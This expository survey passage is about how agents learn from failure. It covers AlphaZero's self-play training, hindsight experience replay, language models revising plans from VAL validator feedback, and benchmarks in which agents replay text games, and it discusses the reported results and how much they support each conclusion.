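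The public accounts of how Alpöge and Claude found their proof are mainly about the mathematics. Torres summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated work under expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither account describes what Lean returned or how Claude used it, and the released code contains only steps that passed, so the proof is not evidence for or against repair.

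## Learning from failure in games and planning

Lean checks a proof step by step, so an agent whose proof fails at least knows where it failed. A chess player who loses, by contrast, knows only the result, and the mistake may have come a hundred moves earlier.

### Why a loss is hard to learn from

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) includes ten games between its program, AlphaZero, and Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. In one of them, Stockfish lost after making 116 moves. Identifying one losing move among 116 takes about 6.9 bits of information, but the game's result (a win, draw or loss) supplies at most 1.6 bits. There may also be no single losing move. The loser may have played well for most of the game, and the winner may have made a bad mistake that the loser missed.

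A player can learn more from the results of many games, but slowly. Suppose two equal players never draw, and a certain move lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from results alone, at the usual 5% significance level, the player needs about 1,600 games with the move and 1,600 without it. A position from the middle of a chess game rarely recurs exactly, so the player couldn't collect that many games.

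### How AlphaZero learned from results

AlphaZero started from random play and knew only the rules. It has a neural network that takes a position *s* and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a value *v* between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player to move. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The current network plays both sides of a game (*self-play*).
2. Before each move, the program simulates 800 possible continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the network considers probable, that have led to positions of high value, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. This is Monte Carlo tree search.
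3. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move from the current position. It divides the counts by their total to get a new set of probabilities, **π**, and draws its actual move from these.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. For every position in the game, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

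The last term just keeps the weights small. The first term moves the predicted value towards the result, and the middle term moves the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. Take a position with three possible moves (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations that chose it | Search probability | Push on the move's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
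| A | 0.60 | 120 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 640 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Training makes move B more probable even if the player chooses it and then loses, because the middle term doesn't include the game's result. GRPO would give every move in the lost game the same negative value.

The game's result directly affects only the value. If the network had predicted +0.2 and the player lost, the squared error is 1.44, and training lowers the value of this position and of every other position that the loser faced. Many of those positions were probably fine, but the mistakes tend to cancel out over many games because squared error is smallest at the average. If players win 60 of 100 similar positions, draw 20 and lose 20, the value settles near 0.4. More accurate values improve the next searches, and those searches provide better targets for training the network on which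 moves to prefer.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. An earlier program, NeuroChess (1995), also learned to predict the final result, but won only 13% of its games against GnuChess.

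### What made this possible

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so its search could work out the position after any sequence of moves and recognise a finished game without playing the moves for real. An agent that answers customers or changes a live database can't try 800 continuations before each action, because it has no exact model of how the customers or the database's users will respond.

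AlphaZero could also make new attempts very quickly, playing 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second, on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. If an attempt at a software task takes an hour, 44 million attempts one after another would take about 5,000 years.

AlphaZero's opponent always matched its strength because both were the same network. If AlphaZero had started by playing Stockfish, it would have lost practically every game and had almost no better results to compare those losses with. By playing itself, it kept producing both wins and losses as it improved. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with its best version so far and replaced that version only when a new one won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights. Coding problems, unlike a self-play opponent, don't get harder as the agent improves.

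### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Some tasks have no opponent to keep the success rate near a half, and a beginner may fail every time. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from these failures called *hindsight relabelling*, in which the learner replaces the goal it was given with one it actually reached. In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can store it as a correct way to reach that spot.

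Relabelling requires knowing what happened, which a verdict doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent has to slide a puck so that it stops 70 cm away:

| Force | Verdict | Where the puck stopped | Lesson after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Missed | 40 cm | To reach 40 cm, use force 3 |
| 5 | Missed | 90 cm | To reach 90 cm, use force 5 |

From the verdicts alone, the agent can learn that forces 3 and 5 are wrong for 70 cm, but not whether the puck stopped short or went too far. It therefore can't relabel either shot with the target it would have hit. The stopping points give it two correct examples. If distance rises evenly with force, these examples suggest a force of 4.2 for the original target.

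Andrychowicz and colleagues state the requirement formally. For any state *s* the agent reaches, there must be a known way to find a goal *m*(*s*) that *s* satisfies. For the puck, *m*(*s*) is its position.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested relabelling, which treats the result of an attempt as if it had been the goal, on strings of *n* binary digits. Each action flipped one digit, and the agent had to reach a given target string. The only feedback was whether the current string matched the target. A standard learning method solved strings of up to 13 digits, and the same method with relabelling solved strings of up to 50. There are about 10^15 50-digit strings, so an agent would almost never reach the target by chance. With relabelling, the agent learns from each attempt how to reach the string it ended on, which also helps it reach others.

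The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a target position. The arm learned none of the three tasks from verdicts alone, but with relabelling it learned to do all of them almost perfectly. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. These rewards carry more information than a verdict, but the arm then failed all three tasks, even with relabelling. One likely reason is that such rewards penalize moving the box the wrong way before the arm has learned to control it, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

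Relabelling helps only if the goal reached is worth practising. The faulty median function correctly solves the task "return the upper middle item of the sorted list", which is close to the original task. But entering a wrong code just leaves a lock closed, and learning how to get checkmated is of little use to a chess player.

Researchers have recently adapted relabelling to language models. In *AgentHER* (2026), a model writes a new instruction that fits what a failed agent actually did. The agent's observations must support every factual claim in the instruction, and two model judges must separately agree that the attempt fulfils it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses relabelled attempts to write notes for later tasks, so the notes can include advice on what to do as well as warnings. Relabelling raised success on every benchmark tested, but the agent also carried out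 the relabelled tasks again, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots that follow written instructions. A robot that can't yet do a task trains on the tasks its failed attempts accomplished, to build up the skills for the original one.

### Language models with a plan checker

In a planning task, the agent writes a whole sequence of actions, and a program can report the first one that fails. These tasks are described in a standard language, PDDL, which specifies what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A program called VAL checks a plan by carrying out its actions in order. In Blocksworld, a common test, the actions move blocks between stacks. Suppose block A is on top of block B and the goal is to put B on A. If the plan starts by picking up B, VAL can report that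 this is impossible because A is on top of it.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gave such messages to GPT-4 on tasks it had already failed. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of 50 Blocksworld tasks and 70% of 50 delivery tasks. These figures don't separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) varied the feedback GPT-4 received on its Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks on a single attempt. With up to 15 rounds and only a verdict from the plan validator VAL, it solved 37 of 50 (74%). It solved 43 of 50 (86%) when it was also told the first error, and the same number when it was told all the errors. They concluded that the level of detail made little difference.

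The data do not fully support that conclusion. With 50 tasks per condition, the 12-point gap between verdicts and first errors is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −4 to +28 points. The experiment also had no fresh retries. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, so repeating the original prompt would have produced the same plan.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added fresh retries and more kinds of task. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and conditions. GPT-4 attempted 100 tasks of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback:

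| Task | One attempt | Verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh retries | 25 fresh retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

On three of the four tasks, more detailed feedback made little difference, and scores were sometimes slightly lower with it. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer. They also note that fresh retries take much less computation. Their feedback prompts included all earlier attempts, so over 15 rounds the model had to read 105 old attempts in total, counting repeats.

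The Blocksworld results only partly support this reading. Fifteen fresh retries raised the score from 40% to 68%, and reporting the first error raised it to 87%. Repeated guessing with a verifier therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, but the error messages clearly added something. With 100 tasks per condition, the 27-point gap between reporting only a verdict and reporting the first error has a margin of error of about 12 points. Reporting the first error also beat 25 fresh retries by 15 points, with a margin of about 11. In graph colouring, extra detail lowered the score by 4 points with a margin of 13, so the apparent harm could easily be chance.

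The type of message may explain the difference between tasks. In Blocksworld, "B has another block on it" practically gives the missing step, moving the other block. In the Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 12 rules out little besides that expression. In graph colouring, recolouring one of two clashing points can create a new clash elsewhere. This fits Ray and Goyal's TextWorld experiment, in which a list of permitted commands helped far more than the location of the error.

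But the model also has to be able to interpret the message. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but gives the actions and conditions unrelated names, so VAL's errors contain the same information in obscure wording. A typical error says that the action "succumb" is impossible because "pain" isn't true of an object. With VAL's feedback, GPT-4 solved 87% of the tasks in Blocksworld and 8% in Mystery Blocksworld.

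### What newer models do

The original tests are now too easy for newer models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld tasks without feedback, compared with about 35% for GPT-4. However, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averages 97% without help on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, the collection that includes the original Blocksworld tests.

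*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. VAL checked the plans but gave the models no feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so meaningless names are no longer the obstacle they were for GPT-4.

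A model can also learn from the checker during training. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models to justify each action and used VAL's feedback to correct them. Accuracy on standard tasks reached 94%, 66 points higher than that of the untrained models.

Detailed feedback still seems to help some newer models. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) describes a system that plans for machines with several parts and revises its plan when a check fails. With full feedback, it succeeded 87.9% of the time using GPT-5, 81.4% using Qwen3.7-Plus and 76.4% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the four versions tested, only the one that never revised its plan succeeded less often than the one with simplified feedback. None of the four retried from scratch after a failure, so the experiment doesn't show whether detailed feedback works better than retrying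 from scratch for these models.

### Agents that replay the same game

Language models can also learn by replaying whole games, though they get far fewer games than AlphaZero did. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had agents play six text adventures repeatedly, with up to 110 commands per game. After each command, the agents received a written reply and any change in score. In *Detective*, for example, an agent that tries to go west through a wall gets the reply "You can't go that way." Many necessary actions earn no points, and some mistakes make winning impossible, with no warning to the agent.

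The table shows the average score over all games played, as a share of the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Flash played in every row except the one for GRPO, which requires a model with trainable weights:

| How the agent learned between games | Average score |
|---|---|
| It didn't | 0.11 |
| Full records of earlier games in the context | 0.13 |
| A running summary of earlier games | 0.25 |
| GRPO on the scores (Qwen3-32B) | 0.30 |
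| Written reflections | 0.32 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 |

After each game, EvoTest has another model read the whole record and propose changes to the player's prompt, settings and memory. The memory includes actions that came just before a rise in the score. EvoTest then chooses between the old setup and the new ones by adding a bonus to each one's average score:

average score + β√(log *N*/(1 + *n*))

*N* is the number of games played so far, *n* is how often the agent has used that setup, and β controls the size of the bonus. Untried setups get a larger bonus, but the agent can return to a reliable old one if a new one does badly. EvoTest's score on *Detective* fell from 0.94 to 0.68 without this rule, and to 0.52 when it couldn't rewrite the prompt.

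He et al. argue that reading the record of a game shows which actions caused trouble, while a single score gives GRPO too little to learn from. Their fairest comparison supports this only modestly. With Qwen3-32B as both player and reviewer, EvoTest averaged 0.35 on three games and GRPO averaged 0.31. Nearly all of that lead came from *Detective*, and GRPO was slightly ahead on one of the other two.

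Another problem with familiar games is that the model may have read about them in training. *Learn2Play Bench* therefore uses 20 new games with hidden and often strange rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times, receiving a written response to every action and a score at the end.

They do improve. On a scale where scores are comparable across games, GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 points between its early and late games, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 and the much weaker GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2. All three used OpenCode, software that lets a model keep files and run calculations as it plays. A separate comparison varied what the agent kept between games:

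| What the agent kept | Kimi K3: average score | Gain | Claude Opus 5: average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Procedures from successful games only | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| Lessons from successes and failures | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Written reflections | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Full records of earlier games | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
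| EvoTest's revisions | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |

Agents without a memory improved little or got worse, so luck alone doesn't explain the gains of agents with one. Agents that kept only procedures from successful games improved less than those that also kept something from their failures, except that Kimi K3 gained less with EvoTest's revisions than with procedures alone. The methods differ in other ways, but the overall pattern suggests that the failures contained useful information.

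Full records worked far better here than in the text adventures, where they barely helped. Newer models may be better at finding what matters in a long record. Records also preserve evidence that a summary can distort. In one game about combining ingredients to make gems, an agent using EvoTest tried one combination, failed, and added a rule to its prompt against many others it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

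People seem to explore more than agents. In games that stayed the same, the top three human players varied their actions more from one game to the next than the agents did. After a drop in score, they set a new personal best in the next game 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) likewise found that people improved faster and more steadily than language models. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the best human player in each game averaged a peak score of 84.3, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1. That comparison favours people because the best of 21 to 30 players was chosen after the games were played. The top five players averaged 75.1.

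Even with a response after every action, agents can miss a mistake whose effects come later. In a game about running a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, then gave each guest the first safe room available. Each assignment looked fine at the time, but together they left a later guest with nowhere safe to sleep. In the next game, the model kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest safe options.
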